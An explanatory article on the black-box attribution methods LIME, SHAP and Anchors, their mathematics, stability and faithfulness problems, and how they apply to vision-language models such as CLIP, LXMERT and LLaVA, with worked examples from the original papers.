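# LIME, SHAP and Anchors, and their limits on vision-language models

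## Black-box explanations and vision-language models

LIME, SHAP and Anchors, introduced between 2016 and 2018, explain a single output of a machine-learning model without access to its internals. Each method changes the input, runs the model again and uses the changes in the output to identify which parts of the input mattered. Vision-language models are neural networks that take an image together with a text, such as a photograph and a question about it. They are harder to explain in this way than image classifiers because their output often depends on a match between something in the image and a word in the text, and a list of important parts has no obvious way to show that match.

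### Explaining one prediction from outside

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The paper defines explaining a prediction as showing a person how the parts of one input, such as words or patches of an image, relate to the model's output for it. This is a narrower task than explaining the whole model. A feature that matters across thousands of photographs may be irrelevant in a particular one, and vice versa.

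All three methods are model-agnostic, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs, not its weights (the numbers that training sets) or its activations (the numbers the network computes from a given input). Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), who present another model-agnostic method for images in *RISE*, point out that most rival methods depend on gradients, feature maps or weights, and that some work only with certain architectures. These requirements are no great obstacle when a model's weights are published, but users of a commercial model behind an interface can only send a picture and a question and receive an answer. Changing the input and observing the output is then nearly the only way to test what the answer depended on.

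LIME, SHAP and Anchors follow the same steps to explain a vision-language model's output, such as its score for how well a photograph of a dog on a lawn matches the sentence "a dog on the grass".

1. Split the input into components, the parts that the explanation treats as units. In the photograph these may be superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds), squares of a grid or whole objects. In the sentence they are usually words.
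2. Make masks. A mask is one choice of which components to keep and which to remove. Written as ones and zeros, one per component, it gives the input's interpretable representation.
3. Turn each mask back into a real picture and sentence, since the model cannot run on a list of ones and zeros. This takes a removal rule, such as painting the missing region grey.
4. Query the model with each rebuilt input and record the output.
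5. Summarise the recorded outputs in a form that a person can read.

The three methods return different results in the last step. LIME fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to the recorded outputs and returns its weights, one for each component. SHAP also returns one number per component, the Shapley value, which is the component's average contribution to the output over all orders in which components can be added. Anchors returns a rule, which is a set of components that with high probability keeps the prediction the same when the rest of the input changes.

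The summaries of LIME and SHAP have the same form, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Here zᵢ is 1 if component i is present and 0 if it is missing, φᵢ is the attribution of that component, and φ₀ is the formula's value when every component is missing. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions they set for such a formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the proof assumes a fixed value for every mask, but someone has to choose how to obtain those values, and this matters a good deal for images.

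The number of possible masks doubles with each added component. LXMERT, a vision-language model described below, represents every picture as 36 objects. An eight-word question brings the total to 44 components and 2⁴⁴ masks, about 17.6 trillion, so in practice a program can use only a sample of them.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, by three choices: how to remove a component, which output to study, and how to summarise the effect. Anchors also fits this scheme if the output studied is whether the predicted label stayed the same. Covert and colleagues trace the underlying idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. That condition is hard to meet with photographs, because replacing a dog with a grey patch also adds the patch, and the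 model may react to it.

The choice of components also limits what can be explained. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent superpixels can express the reason for the label, however many masks the program tries.

### One picture and one sentence in three kinds of model

A neural network computes on numbers, so a vision-language model begins by cutting the picture and the sentence into pieces and giving each piece an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The pieces of the sentence are tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In most recent models, the pieces of the picture are patches, equal squares in a grid. Many of these models use the Vision Transformer, an image encoder that applies the transformer architecture, first developed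 for language, to patches. In a transformer's attention layers, each embedding takes in a weighted mix of the others. After a few layers, the embedding at a patch of fur also carries information about the lawn around it.

The model's patches and the explanation's components need not coincide. One superpixel can cover a dozen patches and clip the corners of several more.

CLIP is the best-known dual encoder, a model that encodes image and text separately and compares the two resulting vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and released its weights. Its image encoder, a Vision Transformer in some versions, turns the photograph of the dog into one vector. Its text encoder splits the lower-cased sentence into tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152,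 adds a marker at each end, and takes the top-layer activations at the closing marker as a summary of the whole sentence. A linear projection then carries each summary into a shared space. The vectors there have 512 numbers in the version with the ViT-B/32 image encoder and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025). CLIP's output is the cosine similarity of the image vector u and the text vector v:

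s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each of CLIP's training batches held N true image-caption pairs, and training raised their similarity while lowering that of the N² − N false pairings. CLIP can therefore classify an image by choosing the candidate caption most similar to it.

CLIP combines image and text only in the final dot product, so it computes the same vector for a photograph whatever sentence accompanies it. The score still depends on image and text jointly, because the dot product multiplies numbers from one by numbers from the other. For example, how much the patches showing a dog add to the score depends on whether the sentence contains the word "dog".

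In a fusion encoder, image and text tokens influence each other inside the network. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) starts with an object detector, which supplies 2,048 numbers and a bounding box for each of 36 objects. The words pass through nine layers of their own and the objects through five. Both then pass through five cross-modality layers, in which every word can draw on the objects and every object on the words, so the embedding of "dog" in the sentence also contains information about the photograph. The model uses an extra token at the front of the sentence to predict whether the picture and sentence match or, if the sentence is a question, to choose an answer from a fixed table, which held 9,500 candidates in training. The detector complicates explanation a little, because it may find other objects once an object's pixels are greyed out. Greying out the pixels is therefore a different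 experiment from deleting the object's numbers.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduces ALBEF, a model that doesn't use an object detector. ALBEF cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and runs them through a twelve-layer Vision Transformer, while six text layers process the sentence. Six further layers fuse the two, and the model outputs a probability that the picture and sentence belong together. ALBEF also computes a similarity score like CLIP's before fusing them, so there are two outputs to explain for the same picture and sentence. Li and colleagues say that CLIP performs remarkably well at image retrieval, but that models of its type cannot handle more complex relations between image and text.

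LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a generative vision-language model, a language model that receives encoded image tokens along with text and answers in text. Its image encoder comes from CLIP. Version 1.5 divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and a small projector converts each one into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the size of the language model's word embeddings. The program joins these vectors to the tokens of a prompt, such as "Is this a dog on the grass?", and the language model processes the whole sequence. It then produces its answer one token at a time, each time using a probability for every entry in its vocabulary.

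LLaVA therefore combines image and text at the input to the language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this design as a minimal template and attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to its training on instructions and responses, more than to its architecture. LIME and SHAP need a numerical output to explain, but LLaVA produces a sentence, so someone must first choose a number to represent it, such as the probability of one particular word or the similarity between the original answer and the answer to a masked input. Many current models reuse CLIP's image encoder, so results about that encoder are relevant to them too. However, LLaVA uses the encoder's grid of patch embeddings and never computes CLIP's similarity score.

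### Interactions and internal representations

The words "not bad" are enough to show why one number per component can mislead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a classifier of reviews for which "not" helps towards a positive verdict in "not bad" but has no such effect in "not good". No single weight for "not" covers both. The cause is an interaction, the part of an output that depends on two or more components together and cannot be split into separate contributions. For components a and b it is

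I = f(a and b) − f(a alone) − f(b alone) + f(neither)

In an invented example, the model's positive score is 0.5 with "not" and "bad" both removed, 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad", and 0.9 with both. Alone, "not" lowers the score by 0.1 and "bad" lowers it by 0.4, so subtracting both from 0.5 would give 0. The interaction between the two words accounts for the difference between 0 and the actual score of 0.9.

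In a vision-language model, one component can be in the picture and the other in the sentence. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that explaining image and text separately misrepresents such models. His example is a system that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and clinical notes. One map highlights the lungs, another highlights "cough", and a doctor concludes that the system combined the two, although it may have relied on the word alone.

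This objection is weaker against LIME and SHAP than against some other methods. If the model ignores the X-ray, hiding parts of it changes nothing and the attributions for those parts come out near zero, unless the software rescales each map to fill the range of colours. However, neither method distinguishes cases where the X-ray and the note each contribute something from cases where they count only in combination. A model could plausibly rely on text alone. In Tan and Bansal's results on VQA, a standard test of questions about pictures, a baseline without access to the pictures scored 44.3 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for LXMERT.

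Interactions concern a network's output, not its internal representations, which are the activations it computes between input and output. These include the activations of single neurons and directions in activation space, which are fixed patterns across many neurons that may be stronger or weaker for a given input. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* covers several ways to study internal representations. In probing, for instance, researchers train a small classifier on the activations to find out whether they encode a given property. In causal tracing, they intervene on activations and measure the effect on the output. Both methods require access to the network's internals, which model-agnostic methods do not need.

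### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. For example, an explanation that highlights the dog when a model reports a dog is plausible even if the model relied on the grass. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also reject better user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it made its predictions.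 They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about images. If a model relied on the road to recognize a car, an explanation that correctly marks the road scores poorly against a human-drawn box around the car. They proposed two automatic tests instead. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the model's output against the share of the picture removed. With a good explanation, the output falls steeply at first, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred picture, and a good explanation gives a large area. They chose the blurred version because the model could classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. For text, researchers erase words in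 much the same way.

The two tests can rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original picture, whereas the paper's version of insertion starts from a black image. It also reports that spread-out maps tend to score better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion. Some insertion scores are hard to take at face value. In a comparison on 2,000 ImageNet photographs in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), RISE scored 0.546 on one network, but random attributions scored 0.233, higher than the 0.154 for occlusion, which hides one region at a time. Both tests rely on removing parts of the image, as do the explanations they evaluate, so an unnatural way of removing them can distort both the explanation and its test.

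Such tests are far from routine for models that combine image and text. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024 and found evaluation largely unsystematic. Most explanations were based on attention weights, while attempts to adapt model-agnostic methods were few and often required heavy computation. Agarwal shows that masking a region with high attention can leave the prediction unchanged, which is a reason to want model-agnostic methods despite the computation.

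Each case below raises two questions. The first is whether the explanation describes the model's behaviour, so that the output changes as the explanation implies when the input changes. The second is whether it describes what the model represents in its activations, such as the dog, the grass or the relation between them. Further queries to the model can answer the first question, at least for the kinds of change that somebody tries, but not the second. Jacovi and Goldberg list among the field's working assumptions that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. If that assumption is false, and two networks compute identical outputs for every input in different ways, LIME, SHAP and Anchors will give the same explanations for both, apart from sampling noise. Telling the networks apart would require examining their internal computations.

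## How LIME explained a husky taken for a wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to find out whether explanations help people notice one. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Its input features came from an early layer of Inception, Google's image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

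Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning then looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background rather than the dog for the husky in snow, and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Three people read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named that cue.

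Ribeiro and colleagues had built the flaw in, so they knew the students' new belief was true. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the extra time. Twelve students had also guessed the answer unaided. Snow also suits LIME because it fills large, uniform patches that a segmentation algorithm can easily separate from a dog.

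### From a photograph to a few weights

LIME starts with the photograph x and its interpretable representation x′, a list of d′ entries, one per superpixel, all set to 1. It then creates N masks z′, choosing at random how many superpixels each mask keeps, and which. For each mask, it greys out the other superpixels to make an altered picture z and runs the model f on it to get the output f(z). For the husky, f(z) is the classifier's probability of "wolf".

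Pictures close to the original count for more in what follows. Each gets the weight

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the original and the altered input, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An unaltered picture has weight 1. Ribeiro and colleagues used L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, for images. For text they used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity.

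The surrogate is g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, with weights w still to be found. Its error is

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

summed over the N masks, so a mistake on a nearly intact picture costs more than the same mistake on a heavily altered one. LIME looks for the g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The penalty is zero if at most K weights differ from zero, and infinite otherwise.

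Testing every possible set of K components would take too long, so LIME chooses a set with Lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to exactly zero by penalising their total size. It then removes the penalty and refits the K remaining weights by least squares to produce the explanation.

LIME repeats the fit for each class it explains. For a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar, Inception assigned probabilities of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". With K set to 10, LIME produced a separate set of superpixels for each label, and the set for "electric guitar" suggested that the fretboard had caused the mistake.

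Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes in 2016. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports an average of 4.4 seconds for InceptionV3, a later version, on a modern graphics processor.

The software that most people run differs from the method in the original LIME paper. By default, it uses 1,000 masks, each of which keeps any given superpixel with probability one half (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). It fills a missing superpixel with that superpixel's average colour instead of grey and measures distance by cosine, with a width of 0.25. It also replaces Lasso with ridge regression, which shrinks weights without removing any. Two studies that report "LIME" results may therefore have used rather different procedures.

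### What a weight means when two components work together

The photograph of a dog on a lawn, with its sentence "a dog on the grass", can be treated as having three components: the dog region, the grass region and the word "dog". An invented model starts from a score of 0.1 and adds 0.2 if the grass is visible. It adds 0.6 if the dog region and the word are both present, but nothing for either alone. The complete input scores 0.9.

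The 2016 paper explained images and texts separately, and later methods combined them, but the same formulas apply to superpixels and words. A surrogate fitted to all eight masks, with a constant term, no penalty, and the squared distance D² equal to the number of missing components, gives the grass a weight of 0.2 at any kernel width σ. The dog region and the word each get 0.59 at σ = 0.5, 0.44 at σ = 1, and 0.30 when σ is very large.

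With a narrow kernel, the fit depends mostly on masks that lack a single component, where removing the dog region lowers the output by the full 0.6. With a very wide kernel, all eight masks count equally, including the four that lack the word, where the dog region makes no difference. Both sets of weights summarize the same model correctly, but neither shows that the dog region and the word share one effect. A reader who adds the two weights at σ = 0.5 would credit the pair with almost 1.2.

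Garreau and Mardaoui derived the general form of this result for a very wide kernel. The weight of a component is then the average output over masks that contain it, minus the average over masks that lack it. They also studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is lit. If the segmentation cuts the shape into p superpixels, each one gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). A shape cut into five superpixels therefore gets about 0.06 per piece, compared with 1 if it lies in a single superpixel. In experiments on a handwritten digit, LIME's weights matched these predictions.

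### Checks against models with known reasons

The husky study tested people, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested the explanations themselves separately, using models they could read directly. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, and restricted each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME, also limited to ten words per explanation, recovered more than 90 per cent of the words the models had used. Another procedure, which removed one word at a time, did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

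This is good evidence of faithfulness in an easy setting. The models took the presence of words as input, and LIME's components were the same words. Superpixels don't match an image network's inputs in this way. Recall also measures only whether the right words appear, not the size or sign of their weights.

In another experiment, a support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, separated online newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

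Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was 57.3 per cent. After they removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, its accuracy rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages but fell to 88.6 per cent on the newsgroup messages. People recruited online, without training in machine learning, also improved the original classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant in LIME's explanations. The retrained classifiers did better on web pages that these people had never seen, so the deleted words must have affected the predictions.

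All of these classifiers are small, and the results date from 2016. For Inception, the largest model in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues had no list of the true reasons for its predictions, and they judged LIME's explanations by whether they looked natural.

"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges that no set of superpixels can explain the case of the sepia-toned photographs. It also acknowledges that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate is faithful to it. The paper suggests measuring how well the surrogate g fits the sampled outputs and showing that figure to the user.

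Later researchers have reported such figures, usually as R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that predicts no better than a constant. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros et al., 2026) reports averages between 0.22 and 0.57 on scanned documents, depending on the choice of components. A heatmap drawn from a surrogate with an R² of 0.22 looks just as definite as one from a surrogate that fits well.

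### One photograph, several explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the proximity weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. Yet *Green LIME* (2025) reports that the most frequent criticism of the method is its instability, since repeated runs on the same input produce different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) adds that a user who sees the explanation change cannot tell whether LIME or the model caused it.

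Random seeds are the simplest source of variation, because each seed produces different masks. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a table of medical data, with 1,000 samples per run. Only three of the top five features came up consistently.

For images, *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels across ten seeds. At a kernel width of 0.25, the average Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks. Two runs therefore shared about 11 of their 20 superpixels on average. Lindl and colleagues found much better agreement when they ran the software's default settings ten times on each of 100 photographs with the segmentation held fixed. Agreement between the rankings of the top ten superpixels was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

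The two measures are not directly comparable, but the distance function probably explains much of the gap. Tan and colleagues describe a kernel width of 0.25 as LIME's default, but their formula uses L2 distance. This gives a picture with 10 of its 20 superpixels missing a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so almost every query is wasted and the ridge penalty pulls all the model's coefficients towards zero. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui report as the default, the same picture has a weight of about 0.5. The severe instability therefore comes from a particular combination of settings, which users can avoid.

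Kernel width is harder to settle because it affects the explanation itself as well as its noise. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, for tabular data, a weight can change sign as the width varies, so the same feature can appear to support a prediction at one width and oppose it at another. In an artificial example in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), explanations were stable deep inside a class but differed strongly between two widths near its boundary. Borderline predictions are often the ones people most want explained. *Green LIME* reports that researchers still have no agreed way to choose the width.

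Segmentation may matter even more. Telnoff and colleagues explained the predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that they had trained to sort scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They compared four ways of segmenting the scans, using the superpixel algorithms Quickshift and SLIC, boxes around the text, and a plain grid. Agreement in the table below is the average rank correlation between repeated runs.

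| Components | Agreement | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

Much of the stability in Telnoff and colleagues' figures seems to come from using few components, although they attribute the gain to components that follow the structure of a document. The grid isn't based on the text at all, yet it is the most stable of the four, presumably because LIME has only 16 weights to estimate. When they combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, agreement fell as low as 0.615. A stable explanation isn't necessarily a good one, since the grid also has the worst deletion score in the table.

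The choice of components also affected whether LIME exposed a shortcut similar to the snow. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier research had found that covering the codes lowers classifiers' accuracy. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five components in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes because it includes only documents where they ranked the code first. Still, a small printed code merges into its surroundings, unlike a field of snow.

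Ordinary photographs have the same problem. In the bachelor thesis *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, Keak (2026) explained one photograph of a golden retriever with three settings of SLIC. With 30 superpixels, some contained both dog and road, so the explanation marked the road as evidence for the breed. With 200, the pieces were too small to recognise. Keak chose 100 because the ears, eyes and mouth were then in separate pieces, which makes the explanation more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

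A much larger comparison, *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and formula on 1,000 photographs and three networks. The score is the gap between the results of removing the least important pixels first and removing the most important first, so higher is better. With thousands of random masks, an unweighted version of LIME scored 25.8 per cent, SHAP's formula 24.0 and RISE's 25.6. With 50 masks, LIME scored 6.8 and RISE 16.0. LIME's low score is unsurprising, because 50 masks are barely enough to determine 49 weights and a constant.

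### What the remedies cost

Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, which hides the variation without reducing it. Using more masks reduces it but requires more queries to the model, and *S-LIME* notes that nobody can know in advance how many masks a given case will need. Another approach replaces random samples with real training examples near the input. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that this can approximate the model badly where training examples are few. This approach also requires access to the training data, which users of a commercial model rarely have.

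*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends a wide kernel, which keeps the weights from vanishing or changing sign. But the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over heavily altered inputs, rather than its behaviour near the photograph being explained. *Locally Invariant Explanations* offers a method that is stable across kernel widths, but near a class boundary, where the output changes fastest, it achieves this stability by choosing smaller attributions.

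Tan and colleagues build the proximity weights into the sampling. Their program keeps each component with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), whereas LIME draws masks evenly and gives the distant ones less weight. With enough masks the two methods give the same answer, but in their tests the new one was stable after 200 to 400 masks and LIME was still unstable after 2,000. The result at σ = 0.25 deserves some suspicion, because the formula then gives a chance of about one in nine million of removing a given component. Nearly all of the few hundred pictures would be the untouched original, so the runs would agree with each other without providing any information about the picture. This problem disappears at larger values of σ, but LIME's disadvantage is also much smaller there.

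Lindl and colleagues changed the removal rule instead, filling missing superpixels with realistic content from a generative model. Their explanations scored better on a test that crops the picture to the highlighted area and checks whether the network still recognises it. Each explanation took about 12 seconds, up from 4.4, and agreement between runs fell from 0.889 to 0.852. They suspect agreement fell partly because what the model paints into one gap depends on which other superpixels are missing.

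## How Anchors found the word that fixed a visual answer

In the 2018 paper that introduced Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues gave Visual7W, an open-ended visual question answering model, a photograph of a dog and asked, "What animal is featured in this picture?" The model answered "dog". They then kept the photograph fixed, varied the question, and found that the word "What" alone was enough to get that answer. The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

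The model gave the same answer after the word "animal" was removed, so its correct first answer is poor evidence that it understood the question. An ordinary accuracy test would still count that first answer as a success.

Two years earlier, in *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had used a precursor of Anchors to find a similar fault in another model. For one picture, the model answered "banana" to about 95 per cent of sampled questions containing "What", including "What is the bed made of?" In "How many bananas are in the picture?", the word "many" was enough to produce the answer "2", and the model gave the same answer when asked about people, zebras and planes.

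### A rule, its precision and its coverage

LIME would give "What" a weight, and readers would have to guess which other questions the weight applied to. The anchor applies only to questions that contain "What", so readers can check whether it covers a given question. If it does, the model's answer for this photograph will almost always be "dog".

Whether a rule counts as an anchor depends on a perturbation distribution, a random procedure for producing altered versions of the input. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. The altered question keeps the length of the original, though not always much of its sense. If x is the original input, z an altered one and f(z) the model's answer to it, then for a rule A

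precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

coverage(A) = probability that z satisfies A

An anchor is a rule that x satisfies and whose precision is at least a chosen threshold, τ. Several rules usually qualify, so Anchors looks for the one with the widest coverage. Without this preference, it could always return a rule containing the whole question, which has a precision of 1 but explains nothing.

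Coverage falls quickly as rules get longer. If the program keeps each word with probability one half, a one-word rule covers half of the altered questions and a four-word rule covers a sixteenth. An empty rule covers all of them. According to the documentation for Alibi, a software library that includes Anchors, an empty rule means the prediction stays the same under nearly all the changes tried, which can happen when a dataset is very imbalanced.

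Under this definition, only a change of answer counts against a rule. If the model's confidence in "dog" fell from 0.9 to 0.4 but "dog" was still the top answer, the altered question would count in the rule's favour. To apply Anchors to a model like CLIP, which outputs a similarity score rather than a label, someone must first turn the score into a label, for instance by having the model choose among several captions.

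When an output had many parts, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one chosen property at a time. In a translation system, the words "This", "is" and "question" in an English sentence were enough for "Esta" to appear in the Portuguese translation. The same approach could work for a vision-language model that answers in sentences, but the explanation would cover only the chosen word.

### The search

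Possible rules, like masks, double in number with each added component, so Anchors builds rules up step by step.

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every altered input.
2. Extend it by one component. For the question about the animal, this gives seven candidates, one for each word.
3. For each candidate, sample altered questions that satisfy it, run the model on them, and estimate the candidate's precision from the share of answers that are still "dog".
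4. Keep the B candidates with the highest estimated precision.
5. Check which of these meet the threshold, and store the valid rule with the widest coverage found so far.
6. Extend the kept candidates by one more component and repeat, discarding any rule whose coverage is no wider than that of the stored one. Stop when no candidates remain.

Adding a component can only reduce coverage, so discarding rules in the last step loses nothing. For example, if the program keeps each word half the time, no two-word rule can match the coverage of "What" once "What" has passed the threshold. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the rule that contains the whole input.

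The third step uses most of the queries. A fixed number of samples would be too many for a clearly weak candidate and too few for candidates that are nearly tied. A few dozen queries will separate a rule that holds 60 per cent of the time from one that holds 95 per cent of the time, but separating 94 from 95 per cent takes more than a thousand.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and tries to find the best one in few pulls. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull is one query to the model. The reward is 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 otherwise.

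They use an existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, which maintains an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision. To find the single best candidate, it repeatedly takes one more sample for the rule with the highest estimate and one for the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the leader's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound, give or take a tolerance ε. The chosen rule A then satisfies

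P(precision(A) ≥ precision(A*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where A* is the candidate with the highest true precision. Another version of the algorithm picks the best B candidates in the same way. If the bounds of a chosen rule still lie on either side of τ, the program continues to sample until it can accept or reject the rule. An accepted rule meets the condition P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, which is the guarantee that Anchors offers.

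The 2018 paper used these settings:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.95 | How often the prediction must stay the same when the rule applies |
| δ | 0.05 | The accepted chance that sampling error makes a bound on precision wrong |
| ε | 0.1 | How far a candidate kept in one round may fall short of the best available |
| B | 10 | How many candidates survive each round |

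A loose ε speeds up the search and may send it in a worse direction, but it does not relax the final threshold of 0.95. Alibi's parameter names can be confusing, because the library calls the paper's ε "tau" and the paper's τ "threshold".

The 2016 precursor kept only one candidate per round, so it could not undo a poor early choice. Anchors keeps ten, a technique called beam search, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. In a photograph with 50 superpixels, two regions that matter only in combination may both miss the top ten in the first round, and the search may then never try them together.

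### Predicting the model's next answer

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Their 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the visual part, they used two images and a different question answering model from the one that answered "dog". They limited this model to its five most common answers.

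Each participant predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Half saw LIME's explanations for the first image and Anchors' for the second, and the other half saw the reverse. Participants could choose "I don't know" and were told to predict only when very confident. In the table below, precision is the share of a participant's predictions that were right, and perceived coverage is the share of questions they made a prediction on.

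| Image | Explanation | Precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
| First | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| First | Anchors | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
| Second | None | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| Second | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| Second | Anchors | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

On the first image, LIME made people far more willing to predict but slightly less accurate. Multiplying the averages gives rough counts for 20 questions. LIME users made about 14 predictions, 8 right and 6 wrong, while Anchors users made about 6, nearly all right. For the second image, the same calculation gives about 8 right and 3 wrong with LIME, and about 5 right and almost none wrong with Anchors.

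LIME users therefore predicted more answers correctly in total, but Anchors users were much less likely to believe something false about the model. That matters more than the total to someone deciding whether to trust the model. The advantage of Anchors is less clear for someone who has to guess every answer anyway.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) describes both LIME and Anchors as producing a region around the input and a simple classifier that approximates the model there. For an anchor, the region is every input that satisfies the rule, and the classifier always returns the same answer. LIME users see the weights but not where they stop being accurate, so they have to judge when a new question is too different for the weights to apply.

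Tests with simulated users on three tables of personal and financial data showed how much LIME's precision depends on judging when its weights apply to a new case. When the simulated user applied the weights to every new case, precision was between 66 and 81 per cent, compared with 93 to nearly 100 per cent for Anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues then let the user rely on LIME only above a confidence threshold, which they tuned on the test data to match the precision of Anchors. After that, neither method consistently covered more cases, though no real user could tune a threshold this way.

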